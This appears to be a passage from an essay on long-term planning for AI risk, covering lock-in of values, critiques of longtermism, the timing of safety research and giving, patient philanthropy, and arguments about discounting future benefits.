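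*The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* (Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz, 2023) offers some evidence about contingency from American municipalities that voted on whether to conserve land. Places where a referendum barely failed went on to hold about 0.5 more referendums, and to pass about 0.28 more, than they otherwise would have. If each extra success replaced a measure that voters had rejected, campaigners later reversed about 28 in every 100 narrow defeats. The contingency of a narrow victory would then be about 0.7, which is high. It would be rash to assume the same for AI law, where a new kind of system can make a rule obsolete within a few years.

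Researchers have begun to gather direct evidence on the values that people build into AI systems. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes a loop in which language models learn people's beliefs from data, repeat them to users, and then learn from what those users write. The hypothesis is that this loop entrenches existing beliefs, makes them less diverse and may eventually lead a population to settle on false ones. The paper models the loop mathematically and offers what it presents as the first real-world evidence that the loop reinforces users' beliefs.

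Evidence that a belief grows stronger does not establish that it will last for decades. The paper leaves open how the loop interacts with forces that encourage people to explore new ideas. Companies also replace their models often, so a value in one model persists only if it passes to the next, perhaps through shared training data or users' habits. MacAskill has a similar worry about a later stage, when people could choose the preferences of nearly every new mind. Even without a dictator, they might then entrench whatever moral views prevailed at the time.

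### The dispute over present and distant AI harms

Critics of longtermism argue that interest in lasting effects has drawn attention away from people AI is already harming. One such critic is AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that investigates automated decision-making. In its position paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take long-term risks seriously but see three weaknesses in how longtermists and effective altruists handle them.

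The first weakness is what they call technological determinism. If writers treat AGI as certain to come, the debate shifts to how people should control it, and citizens lose the chance to ask whether they want it. The second is false precision. Estimates of when AGI will arrive are personal judgments about something unprecedented, unlike the odds of a coin toss. If writers multiply even a 1 per cent chance by an almost endless number of future people, no harm to the present generation can outweigh the result. The third is what they call an illusion of neutrality. Nearly everyone agrees that extinction would be bad, so a calculation about it looks impartial, but it leaves out dignity and basic rights because they are harder to count.

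The Brussels think tank CEPS made a related case a year earlier in *The longtermist fear of a future malevolent superintelligence is hindering our progress* (2024). It argues that longtermists in effect set the discount rate at zero and then single-mindedly try to avoid the worst case. Policymakers, by contrast, have to balance survival with education, work, health and ecosystems. They also have to count the benefits society could lose if governments stopped AI development, such as help in cutting carbon emissions or tracking infectious diseases.

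Both papers define longtermism in its strong form, as the view that the far future should come first. The worry about enormous numbers is a powerful objection to that view. It has much less force against a planner who looks thirty or fifty years ahead, since nothing in the comparison of A and B involves trillions of future people. But she still has to guard against false precision. The one-half chance in that example was an assumption, and we saw that a figure above 60 per cent would change the answer. She should try a range of figures and be suspicious of any ranking that depends on one of them. The units may also leave something out. If the faulty program in Problem A violates people's basic rights, some moral views would forbid her to leave it running for the sake of 50 extra units elsewhere.

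Some of the criticism is weaker. CEPS says longtermists overlook threats such as climate change and pandemics, but Ord's chapter lists climate change and engineered pandemics among the existential risks. CEPS also gives the chance that an effect never materialises as one reason to discount. That chance is a good reason to lower an estimate, but a planner who has already weighted the effect by its probability would count the chance twice by also discounting for it.

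Loi and colleagues suspect that longtermists neglect dangers with complicated causes. For example, human rights violations might weaken democracy, which could make countries less able to cooperate and leave them unable to deal with an existential threat. This is a fair criticism of anyone who studies only misaligned AI, but it also supports taking a longer view, because it means present abuses can do lasting harm. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) similarly suggests ways existing and near-term systems could affect the existential risk from other sources. MacAskill's essay on concentrated power is also largely about institutions.

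This overlap supports the usual reply to the critics that many measures serve both purposes. A legal right to challenge automated decisions would help people who lose their benefits this year, and could limit what a more authoritarian government does with the same systems in 2050. Independent inspectors with access to a company's models could test them for discrimination and for dangerous capabilities, although the two tests need different experts. Loi and colleagues accept that near-term accountability work and long-term safety research could in theory inform each other. They think this exchange fails when one side treats extinction as categorically more important than anything happening now.

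Whether talk of extinction distracts people from current harms is partly an empirical question. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, cites an experiment in which Hoes and Gilardi exposed people to stories about existential risk from AI. The participants became more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about current harms. The review notes that this doesn't settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

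*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into steps and questions each one. For example, some critics say that talk of extinction creates hype and investment, which then crowd out concern for present harms. The paper suggests a simpler explanation, in which ChatGPT attracted the investment and the investment then made people worry more about extinction. But it accepts that technology executives could distract from current harms when they resist regulation and propose to regulate themselves.

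People can care about several problems at once more easily than they can fund and staff work on all of them. Loi and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They also say its fellowship programme placed a fellow with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the US Senate's work on AI policy. These facts show influence, but not what would have happened otherwise. Work on algorithmic discrimination lost funding if the money came out of a fixed budget for AI policy, but not if it would otherwise have gone to malaria nets. Competition is easiest to see inside a single institution, such as a regulator with ten inspectors or a parliamentary committee with time for one bill.

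In those cases the planner has to compare what one more inspector or hour would achieve on each problem. Even if the lasting problem is larger overall, nine inspectors may already be working on it, and a tenth might do more good on a present harm that nobody is investigating.

A few measures reduce one danger but increase another, and more money wouldn't remove the conflict. MacAskill observes that widespread surveillance could help a government prevent attacks with new biological weapons, but could also help it hold on to power. Such surveillance would reduce the risk of one lasting harm while increasing the risk of another, and it would harm the people being watched from the first day.

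## Which work to do early and which to leave for later

A problem that will matter in 2045 can deserve some kinds of work today and not others. A planner who has chosen it still has to decide whether to spend this year on research, training, recruiting or saving money, and some of these lose most of their value if she does them at the wrong time.

Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, examines this choice for people who expect to work on the problem for decades. Of the five effects he describes, nearsightedness makes an hour of work worth more the later it is done, while course setting, self-improvement, growth and serial depth can all make it worth more early on.

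### Why direct research often gains from waiting

The further away a threat is, the less anyone knows about what form it will take, how likely it is and what would help. Ord calls this nearsightedness. His example is a researcher who spends ten years on ways to make self-improving AI safer. She may learn afterwards that AI wasn't the most important risk, or that she had picked a minor part of it. Perhaps mainstream AI researchers would have solved the same problem anyway, or regulation would have done more than any technical fix. Nobody could blame her for failing to foresee this, but she exposed herself to more bad luck than she had to, because she could have done the work later, when she would have known more about what to work on.

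The history of AI since then supports him, at least for technical work. A safety researcher in 2014 had no large language models to test her ideas on and could only guess what they would be like, while someone who starts today can run experiments on them in an afternoon.

When planners can't foresee clearly which problems will matter, early work on specific solutions to specific problems loses the most value. Money, political influence and people with broad skills lose much less, because planners can direct them to whatever turns out to matter.

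### What gains from an early start

Course setting means checking whether a whole effort is heading in the right direction, and changing course if it isn't. Ord imagines a movement that trains specialists in a single risk when it should be training people who could work on several. If the organisers notice the mistake in the second year, they have only a few people to retrain, but by the tenth year they will have misdirected people's careers for a decade.

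Self-improvement covers anything that lastingly increases what a person can do and takes little effort to maintain. Someone who finishes a degree at 25 might use it for forty years, compared with only twenty for someone who finishes at 45. Political influence, better time management and anything that makes an organisation less likely to collapse also count. Detailed knowledge of this year's AI models probably doesn't, because people have to keep updating it.

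Growth is work that produces more resources for later. A donor can invest money, a charity can run a fundraising campaign, and a movement can recruit people who then recruit others. Ord thinks an hour of early movement building could well produce a hundred extra hours of labour later.

Serial depth is the number of stages that people have to complete one after another. Adding builders to a skyscraper doesn't let them put up the tenth floor before the ninth. Deep research may be similar, if each question makes sense only once somebody has answered the one before. The four-year safeguard in the earlier example has serial depth if hiring more engineers wouldn't speed it up. Ord is less certain of this effect than of the others. The classic business text on it is *The Mythical Man-Month*, a book about late software projects, but he notes that business examples seem to involve a couple of years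 at most. Somebody who starts early to allow for a long series of stages may also complete them all on the wrong problem.

Ord also finds it quite plausible that specific research done now has less than a tenth of the expected value of research done later, and that work on growth or direction could have ten times as much value. If both comparisons use the same baseline, an hour of early recruiting could be worth a hundred times as much as an hour of early research. These numbers are guesses, and he asked others to build proper models. But they explain why he advised putting more effort into direction, self-improvement and growth over the following decade, and shifting towards research on specific risks in the decades after that.

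### How much growth multiplies early work

Resources that grow by a fraction g each year multiply by (1 + g)^t over t years. The table shows what one unit becomes at 3 per cent a year, a typical return on investments, and at 10 and 25 per cent, rates that a young movement might manage for a while.

| Growth per year | After 10 years | After 25 years | After 35 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.3 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
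| 10% | 2.6 | 10.8 | 28 |
| 25% | 9.3 | 265 | 2,465 |

At a growth rate of 10 to 25 per cent a year, a unit invested in growth today becomes 2.6 to 9.3 units in ten years. If each unit also does ten times as much good when spent on later, better-informed research, investing in growth does 26 to 93 times as much good as spending on research today. Ord's hundredfold return looks possible but hard to achieve. If an hour of recruiting at first brings in only one more hour, reaching that return requires the movement to grow by 14 to 20 per cent a year for 25 to 35 years.

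Rates like that do occur. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, cite a rough estimate that the money committed to effective altruism grew by 37 per cent a year from 2015 to 2021. But in the bottom right of the table, a community of 100 people grows to nearly 250,000 after 35 years, which shows why nobody should assume such a rate will last for long.

Growth slows once a movement has reached most of the people who are likely to join. Suppose a community of 100 people grows by 25 per cent a year and can never exceed 1,000. It reaches that size in a little over ten years. If organisers recruit ten more people at the start, it gets there about five months sooner, and from then on the extra recruits make no difference to its size. This is an advancement in the sense of the previous section, and its value doesn't compound. Outreach that raises the maximum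 size is worth far more. Ord suggests treating it as self-improvement, as when an organisation that used to raise $10,000 a year becomes able to raise $1,000,000.

Ord warns that fast growth may also dilute a movement's core values or make its collapse more likely. If 5 per cent of the resources shift to other purposes each year, the ten-year multiples fall from 2.6 and 9.3 to about 1.6 and 5.6. A 5 per cent yearly chance of total collapse lowers the averages by the same amount, although the movement then keeps either everything or nothing. In October 2022, Cook and Corlouer named the FTX Foundation among the organisations with a crucial role in funding work on AI risk. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange behind it, went bankrupt the next month, and charities that had hired people in reliance on the foundation's promises had to find other money.

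### The case for doing some research first

Readers of the Effective Altruism Forum questioned Ord's order of work the day after he posted the essay there. One argued that a movement needs something to form around, and that interesting research attracts people who want to do research, while talking about research attracts people who like to talk. The same reader thought that concrete projects teach things that theorising would not, and compared them to agile software development, in which programmers try something, see how it works and then decide what to do next. The reader's last argument was that people should do good work while they have the chance, since a movement may disband and its members may lose interest.

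The argument about learning is the strongest objection to Ord's position. Nearsightedness is a lack of information, so waiting helps only if the information arrives. Some of it arrives without any effort from the planner, as AI companies release new systems. But if nobody studies how those systems fail, people in ten years could be nearly as nearsighted as they are now.

The risk that people will drift away is a weaker argument for early research. With a 5 per cent yearly chance of losing the movement, there is about a 60 per cent chance that it will still exist in ten years. If an hour of research will be worth ten times as much then as it is now, it is still worth about six times as much on average after allowing for that risk. To justify early research on these grounds alone, a planner would have to think the tenfold guess is far too high or her colleagues are unusually likely to leave.

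Ord had already conceded much of this in the essay. He accepts that people may need early research to find out whether a risk is credible, to win academic respect for the subject and to stop a movement from becoming too abstract to hold together, but he still counts these as reasons of direction and growth. A planner who funds early research for these reasons should therefore prefer a project that several students can join, or one that could show that her whole plan is mistaken, over a small piece of a finished solution.

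Another reader pointed out that fewer people will have worked on a crisis that comes early. If AI might arrive in ten years or in fifty, and most safety research will happen after year twenty, then a researcher today contributes a much larger share of the total effort if it arrives in ten. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) models this idea and compares "soon" scenarios, in which human-level AI comes within 20 years, with "later" ones, in which it takes 20 to 70.

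When nobody knows how hard a problem is, he assumes, the chance of solving it rises with the logarithm of the effort. Returns then diminish as in the previous section's example, and each doubling of the effort helps by the same amount. The value of work aimed at soon scenarios, relative to work aimed at later ones, is the product of three ratios:

(chance of soon ÷ chance of later) × (relevance of today's work to soon ÷ its relevance to later) × (total work on later ÷ total work on soon)

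Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They thought AI was only about a fifth as likely to come soon as to come later, but their median estimates still implied that direct work on the early case was roughly three times as valuable (0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3).

He then built a second model that counts only the future work that today's work attracts. It multiplies the first ratio by the relative amount of work people had already done on each problem, which gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66. By this estimate, work aimed at later scenarios is about 1.5 times as valuable as work aimed at earlier ones. He designed the two models to err in different directions and expected the truth to lie between them.

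In the first model, combining the lowest estimates for each ratio gives 0.12, and combining the highest gives 153. Cotton-Barratt cautiously concluded that neither kind of work is better than the other by several orders of magnitude, and found weak support for doing more work on early scenarios. This still counts against a plan that postpones all direct research.

### How the 2014 advice has aged

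Ord took his dates from a survey of 174 experts. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and the median among a group of leading AI researchers was 2050. He concluded that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away, which left plenty of time for a movement to grow.

According to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord thought by July 2026 that transformative AI was likely a decade away, although he had argued earlier that year that anyone's estimate should cover a very wide range of dates. His central guess seems to have moved by only a few years, from around 2040 to the mid-2030s, though the comparison is loose because human-level and transformative AI are different thresholds. The time remaining on his estimate has shrunk mostly because years have passed.

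This makes a large difference to the case for growth. At 25 per cent a year, one unit becomes 265 in 25 years but only 9.3 in ten, and it roughly doubles in three, which is all the time some people expect before transformative AI. The decade that Ord set aside for growth ended in 2024 in any case. A reader following his timetable would now be moving from recruitment to research, and would have reason to move faster if she expects AI sooner than he does. Ord told Wiblin that he favours a balanced portfolio and rejects blanket advice to take on only work that produces results quickly, but he hasn't replaced the old timetable with a new rule.

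In January 2026 Toby Tremlett featured the old essay on the Forum again and asked whether the community had spent the intervening decade well. He polled readers on whether it should have invested more in community growth and less in research. One person leaned towards yes, arguing that effective altruists still lack the talent and power that big problems demand, and that the movement had several times drained people and money from projects that were good at recruiting. Another suggested learning from the School for Moral Ambition, which had got Harvard students to consider meaningful careers instead of highly paid ones. A third said she based her answer mostly on her view that people with short AI timelines dominate the discussion more than their arguments deserve.

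Three comments from people who cared enough to post are weak evidence, and none of the commenters estimated what the research achieved or what the same effort would have done for recruitment. The question also rests on the assumption that research and recruitment compete. If the reader in 2014 was right that good research attracts researchers, cutting it could have left the community smaller and less informed.

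### Investing money now to give later

Money is more flexible than most resources, and if invested it can grow while its owner decides how to use it. The economist Philip Trammell developed the idea of patient philanthropy, which means investing money now to give it away much later, perhaps after a century or more.

*A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* compares giving cash to the world's poorest people now with investing the money and giving it later. World shares have returned about 5.2 per cent a year after inflation over the past 125 years, while income at the tenth percentile worldwide has risen by about 2.6 per cent a year over the past 35. In the model, a dollar does half as much good for someone with twice the income. After 35 years at these rates, the invested gift is 5.9 times as large and its recipients have about 2.5 times the income, so it does about 2.4 times as much good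 as it would have done at the start. If there is also a 1 per cent chance each year of losing the money, for example because a later trustee diverts it, the expected good falls to about 1.7 times as much.

Readers raised the problem of saturation here too. If other donors will have paid for the best health programmes within five years, a patient donor will have to settle for the next best. In *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, Bouchard (2025) objects that poor recipients could put the money into an index fund themselves and earn the same return. If they would rather spend it on a roof or a doctor, that is some evidence that they need it more now. But this objection doesn't answer a donor who wants to help people born in 2100, since today's recipients have no duty to save for them.

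Other donors' spending can matter as much as the rate of return. *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell, 2024) models two funders who support the same cause, one of whom cares less about later years. In the simplest cases, the impatient funder pays for everything at first, and the patient one gives nothing until the other's money has run out. The impatient funder can spend faster than she otherwise would, because she knows the patient one will cover the later years.

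Donors in the United States held almost $150 billion in donor-advised funds, accounts for money they have already set aside for charity, and critics accuse them of hoarding it. In 2021 two senators introduced a bill that would have pushed these donors to pay the money out sooner. In Trammell's model, such a rule is nearly as bad for a small patient funder as confiscating her money when impatient donors control most of the funding for her cause. She has to spend more in years when, from her point of view, the cause already has more than enough, which leaves her less for the years when it has nothing. The funders in his model, however, plan over an infinite future and never face a date after which their money might be useless.

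### The case for spending on AI sooner

How fast a funder should spend to help AGI go well depends partly on when it expects AGI to arrive. Cook and Corlouer built a tool that calculates the best spending rate for a single funder. In their model, spending buys research and influence, which raise the chance of success slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. For a problem of medium difficulty, the best rate for the years up to 2030 was about 30 per cent of capital a year if the funder's median date for AGI was 2030, 12 per cent if it was 2040 and 10 per cent if it was 2050. They estimated actual spending at 3 per cent at most. The inputs are their own guesses, and they admit that the model deals poorly with research that other people pay for. In most cases, the ideal plan was only 5 to 15 per cent better than spending each year's investment returns and leaving the capital alone.

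*How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* describes a model with much slower spending. Its funder invests everything while AGI is very unlikely to come within the decade, and spends about 3 per cent a year once the median date is a few decades away or less. Much of the difference may come from how the funders value money left over when AGI arrives. The funder in this model values it because it can still pay for good things if the world survives. Cook and Corlouer's funder cares only about whether AGI goes well, so money she still has then is worth nothing to her. A donor choosing between the models should first ask what she would use her savings for in 2045.

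A newer reason to hurry, unrelated to the date of AGI, is that Anthropic employees may soon give away billions of dollars. Many of them sympathise with effective altruism, and their shares have become very valuable. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that all seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, and that in early 2026 the company let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of shares. Kaufman (2025), in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, reasoned that if billions of dollars are about to reach the causes he supports, his own money will do more good before they arrive. He usually gives 50 per cent, and he was considering drawing on his savings to give more. *Philanthropy needs ambitious projects immediately* reverses its author's earlier suggestion to save in order to give later,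 for a similar reason.

Kaufman and Trammell both reason that a donor does best to give in the years when others give too little. Trammell's patient funder waits because other people's money comes early. Kaufman expects that money to come late, so he gives sooner. The risk is that a donor wrongly predicts what others will do. Charities that expanded to absorb FTX's money in 2022 were also relying on wealth that existed mostly on paper.

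### What it is worth to keep options open

Option value is the benefit of leaving a choice open until you know more. Suppose a donor can do 10 units of good by funding a training programme now. If she waits a year, there is a one-in-five chance of an emergency in which the same money would do 40 units. If the emergency doesn't come, she funds the programme then and does 9. Waiting is worth 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 9 = 15.2 units on average, so she should wait. But suppose other donors would have filled the programme by then, and the best remaining option would do only 2 units. Waiting is then worth 9.6 units, so she should give now.

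Founders Pledge (2020), a charity that helps entrepreneurs give money away, proposed a fund along these lines. The fund would invest by default, possibly for centuries, and make a grant only when there was a strong case that giving was better than investing. The Patient Philanthropy Fund started the following year with a target of $100 million and an initial $1 million from donors including Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Trammell, who helps manage it, expects it to do the most good if need suddenly rises or other funding falls (Inside Philanthropy, 2021).

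An approaching AI crisis could be an emergency of this kind. Cook and Corlouer added a "fire alarm" to their model, a short period in which the funder knows that AGI is about to arrive. With a year's warning and 20 per cent of her money kept for that year, the result was 56 per cent better than with no alarm. Cook and Corlouer were surprised to find that the alarm also made it best to spend faster beforehand, so keeping a reserve doesn't justify spending little in the meantime.

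Money held in reserve can also buy only what is available when a warning comes. A funder with a year's warning still couldn't finish the four-year safeguard, or hire experienced people if nobody had trained them. Holding money in reserve is worth more if other people have spent the years before the warning on training and on the slowest research.

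## Whether a benefit counts for less because it comes later

A planner who starts a four-year safeguard today, or a donor who saves for an emergency, gives something up now for a later benefit. Whether that is worthwhile depends partly on how much the later benefit should count. In the earlier comparison, the lasting gap in the law (Problem B) came out ahead of the brief fault in a benefits program (Problem A) by 250 to 200, but a discount rate of about 1 per cent a year removed its lead.

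Pure time preference means giving a benefit less weight only because it comes later, leaving aside interest on money that arrives early, future wealth, and the chance that the benefit never comes. Suppose a planner can spare one of two equally well-off strangers a year of severe pain. One would suffer it in 2027 and the other in 2057, and the treatment costs the same and is certain to work for either. If the planner still thinks she has more reason to help the first stranger because that pain comes sooner, she has a pure time preference.

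Kelleher (2024) explains in *Temporal Discounting and Climate Change* that, if the rate of pure time preference is δ, a policy that reduces well-being by one unit this year is worth adopting only if it adds at least 1 + δ units next year. At 3 per cent, a benefit that comes thirty years later has to be about 2.4 units. Kelleher distinguishes this rate from the consumption discount rate, which applies to goods and money and also allows for growing wealth. Economists usually mean the consumption rate by "social discount rate", so a government that discounts at 3 per cent may have little or no pure time preference.

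### The weights at ordinary rates

The table shows how much weight a benefit keeps if pure time preference is the only reason to discount it.

| Rate per year | 2 years | 10 years | 100 years | 400 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.37 | 1 in 54 |
| 3% | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.05 | 1 in 136,000 |
| 5% | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.008 | 1 in 299 million |

The choice of discount rate hardly matters over two years but matters enormously over four hundred. No single rate reproduces the two-year cut-off, and the rates economists use are far too low to justify it. Even at 5 per cent a year, a benefit three years away keeps 86 per cent of its weight. Reducing its weight to 10 per cent would take a rate of about 115 per cent a year.

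Ordinary rates can still decide close cases. *The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿* (Mogensen, 2019) describes a dispute about climate policy between the economists William Nordhaus and Nicholas Stern. Nordhaus set pure time preference at 1.5 per cent. Stern rejected pure time preference as unethical and used a rate of 0.1 per cent only to allow for the risk of human extinction. A benefit a century away keeps about 23 per cent of its weight at Nordhaus's rate and 90 per cent at Stern's. In the earlier comparison, Problem A comes out ahead by 196 to 175 at Nordhaus's rate, while Problem B comes out ahead by 244 to 200 at Stern's.

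### The case for a zero rate

Moral philosophers mostly side with Stern. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick allowed people to give distant effects less weight because they were uncertain, but not merely because they were distant. In 1928 Frank Ramsey, whose work underlies the modern theory of discounting, called pure time preference "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination. John Rawls, a leading critic of utilitarianism, rejected it too, so the case for a zero rate doesn't depend on utilitarianism.

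The basic argument against discounting later benefits is that a person's date of birth makes her no less deserving and her needs no less pressing. A year of severe pain feels the same in 2057 as in 2027. *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk* (Mintz-Woo, 2019) discusses an example from the philosopher John Broome, in which people living before Caesar's wars compare them with the World Wars. At a discount rate of only 1 per cent a year, someone in 50 BC would have had to treat one death at the time as worse than nearly 400 million deaths in 1940, several times the death toll of the Second World War. Today we would find this judgment absurd, and Broome points out that people in Caesar's time could have known we would.

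In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, Parfit examined six arguments for discounting and rejected them all. Two concern investment returns and future wealth, which the next section covers. Another is that a democratic government should discount if its voters care less about the future. Parfit replied that this argument is about whether a government should overrule its voters, not whether the voters are right. In 1992 he and the economist Tyler Cowen extended the case against discounting in "Against the Social Discount Rate".

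On the argument from probability, distant effects deserve less weight because they are less likely to happen. Parfit agrees that unlikely effects deserve less weight, but says planners should discount for probability, not for time. Suppose radioactive waste might leak in 400 years. If doctors will probably have a cure by then, the leak will probably kill fewer people, which is a good reason to worry less about it but no reason to care less about the people who do die. Uncertainty also doesn't grow by a fixed percentage each year. A planner can be surer that a sealed container will have corroded after 400 years than after 40.

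To illustrate the danger of using time as a substitute, Parfit makes the much-repeated claim that at a discount rate of 5 per cent, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 400 years. The correct figure is roughly 300 million, since 1.05^400 is about 3 × 10^8. Reaching a billion would take about 425 years, or a rate of about 5.3 per cent. He also says that at 10 per cent, effects next year count for more than ten times as much as effects in twenty years, but the true ratio is about six. Neither error harms his argument, since letting 300 million people die to save one is hardly more acceptable than letting a billion die.

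The argument from special relations starts from the common belief that people may favour their own children. We might then favour our grandchildren a little less, and later generations less still. Parfit accepts part of this but thinks the discount should eventually level off, because it is hard to see why the sixteenth generation should matter less to us than the fifteenth. He also thinks the discount shouldn't apply to grave harms. If fallout from an American nuclear test would kill several people, the government couldn't justify moving the test to the Indian Ocean by saying that the victims would be foreigners.

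According to the argument from excessive sacrifice, without discounting, the present generation would have to give up almost anything for a small benefit that lasts long enough. Parfit replies that someone who finds this sacrifice excessive should limit it directly. Suppose a government can prevent either a minor catastrophe soon or a major one later, at the same cost. Preventing the major one requires no extra sacrifice, but a discount rate could still lead the government to prevent the minor one instead.

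Cowen and Parfit also address the objection that a zero discount rate counts our descendants' interests twice, because people now alive already care about them. They answer that if someone rescues her best friend, the friend's life and the value of the friendship to the rescuer are both real benefits, and we should count both.

These replies show that planners should generally account for each reason separately instead of hiding it in a discount rate. They do less to show that the reasons themselves are weak. Philosophers who defend discounting have focused on special relations and probability.

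### Partiality towards nearer generations

Mogensen thinks Parfit dismissed special relations too quickly. Mogensen says he cares more about his wife than about anyone else, but doesn't think other people have a lower moral status. Similarly, people now alive might have good reason to care more about their children's generation than about later ones, even though everyone's welfare matters equally from an impartial point of view. He calls this "discounting for kinship".

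He doubts that grave harms are an exception. Most people would think it worse to divert a runaway trolley towards their own child than towards a stranger, so relationships seem to affect how wrong it is to cause harm. He adds that large policies change who meets whom and therefore who is born. After a few centuries, perhaps nobody affected by a climate policy would have existed without it. On some accounts of harm, such a policy can't harm those people, because it doesn't make them worse off than they would otherwise have been.

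Mogensen agrees with Parfit that the discount has to level off, because we have some duty to every stranger alive today and our own descendants shouldn't count for less than strangers do. A constant rate of 1.5 per cent a year breaks this rule. After 500 years it gives a descendant 1/1,710 of the weight of someone alive now, which would be acceptable only if we also valued one member of our own group above 1,710 living strangers. Mogensen finds that ratio excessive and thinks it plausible that the weight should never fall below 1/500.

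Kinship also gives no reason to discount people who aren't our descendants. A childless Norwegian deciding whether to help a family in Chad now or one in 2080 is equally unrelated to both. Mogensen answers that on global problems the relevant agent is humanity as a whole, and everyone in the next generation is the child of someone now alive. He imagines two strangers who can save two of three drowning people, but only by acting together. Each stranger has one child among the three. Together the parents have most reason to save both children, though neither has any special reason to save the other's child.

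The example is persuasive for two parents who can decide together, but less so for eight billion people who can't. Mogensen leaves open who belongs to the "world community" and how a group that is nobody's parent could have a parent's reasons. Even if he is right, the discount would barely affect a thirty-year plan, because everyone over thirty in 2056 is already alive and most of the others will be the children or grandchildren of people alive now.

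Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, defends the view that closeness in time matters in itself, which he calls Robust Temporalism. On this view, closeness always strengthens some duties, including the duty to save lives, and we must sometimes save fewer people because they are nearer in time.

Lloyd's main example is a woman who will spend the rest of her life in a military bunker. She can disarm only one of two missiles. The first will kill 5,000 people in five days, and the second will kill 6,000 people in seventy years. Lloyd reports that many people he has asked think she should save the 5,000. A very low discount rate would justify that choice, since at about 0.26 per cent a year the two groups count equally.

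Surveys have produced mixed results. In a 2003 study by Shane Frederick, 64 per cent of respondents said that a death from pollution in 100 years was as bad as one next year. But when asked how many lives a programme would have to save 100 years from now to match one that saves 100 lives this year, the median respondent said 324, which implies a discount rate of about 1.2 per cent a year. Lloyd argues that the two answers are compatible, because people can think two deaths equally bad and still feel a stronger duty to prevent the nearer one. Frederick warned that merely asking the question may lead people to think they ought to discount. Some respondents may also have discounted the later lives partly because they doubted that the programme would work.

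Ramsey's complaint about weak imagination is less convincing in the bunker example. People may picture their own old age less vividly than their present lives, but they probably don't picture 5,000 strangers today more vividly than 6,000 similar strangers in seventy years. Lloyd suggests making sure of this by telling respondents that the two towns will be almost identical.

It is harder to explain why closeness in time should matter. Lloyd's explanation relies on what he calls a region of moral concern, which is everything a person can still affect from where she is now. The woman in the bunker and the people who live in the first town five days later can affect nearly all the same events. People living seventy years later will be too late to affect many of them. Lloyd argues that sharing this burden creates a special obligation, much as friendship does.

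The explanation does at least answer Parfit's comparison with space. Parfit points out that nobody cares a certain percentage less about people for each yard they are away. On Lloyd's account, two people living at the same future date have regions that overlap equally with ours, wherever they are, so his view doesn't imply a weaker duty to save people who live further away. But Lloyd admits that he doesn't yet know how to define the degree of overlap. The boost also applies only to people capable of moral agency, so a newborn baby in the first town seems to gain nothing from being close in time. And it is far from obvious why two people who can prevent the same events should owe each other more help.

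Like Mogensen, Lloyd thinks no distance in time could justify saving one person today instead of a billion later, so the weight he gives to later lives also levels off above zero. This can make a planner change her mind without learning anything new. Suppose lives count fully now but only half as much if the danger is ten or more years away. If she must choose between saving 100 people in twenty years and 120 people in thirty years, she will prefer to save the 120, since she halves both numbers. Twenty years later, she will compare 100 with half of 120, which is 60, and prefer to save the 100. Lloyd replies that a good person's duties can change predictably, as when a man who funds his wife's museum knows that he will one day remarry and owe more to someone else. That may excuse the change morally, but it is still a practical problem for anyone running a project that takes decades.

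Lloyd applies his view to a well-known comparison in effective altruism. Donors can save a life by giving about $3,500 to fight malaria. On the lowest cost estimate for reducing the risk of extinction from biotechnology, each future life costs $7 on average, so $3,500 would add about 500. The malaria donation is then better only if distant lives count for less than about 1/500 as much as present ones. But the biotechnology estimates range from $0.10 to $100 per year of life. At $100, a seventy-year life costs $7,000, and the malaria donation is better even without discounting. The comparison therefore depends at least as much on the thousandfold uncertainty about cost as on how much distant lives count.

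### Discounting for events that make a policy irrelevant

Mintz-Woo defends a positive discount rate without claiming that later well-being is worth less. He uses time as a stand-in for the growing chance of an event after which the choice of policy no longer makes a difference. The event must be one that the planner's model leaves out, and what follows it must be equally good or bad whichever policy she chose.

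Suppose a planner compares two climate policies for the year 2100. If people still live on Earth, one policy is worth 100 units that year and the other 90. There is a 10 per cent chance that humanity will have died out for unrelated reasons, which would give the year some value u under either policy. The difference between the policies is then:

(0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × u) − (0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × u) = 9

The unknown u cancels out, so the planner can multiply the benefits by 0.9 and compare the policies without deciding how bad extinction would be. Mintz-Woo sees this as the main advantage of discounting this way over Broome's preferred method, which is to list every outcome with its value and probability. Broome's method makes it clearer why each effect has the weight it has, but it requires the planner to decide how bad extinction would be, which is very difficult and doesn't affect this choice.

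In a sample calculation for climate policy, Mintz-Woo adds 0.1 per cent a year for extinction, 0.01 per cent for people leaving Earth, and 0.01 per cent for people staying but becoming immune to the climate, which gives a discount rate of 0.12 per cent a year. At that rate, a benefit 100 years away keeps 89 per cent of its weight, and one 400 years away keeps 62 per cent. He gives little weight to a breakthrough in AI because past forecasters often predicted one 15 to 25 years away, but he allows that rapid technological progress could make the two 0.01 per cent figures much larger.

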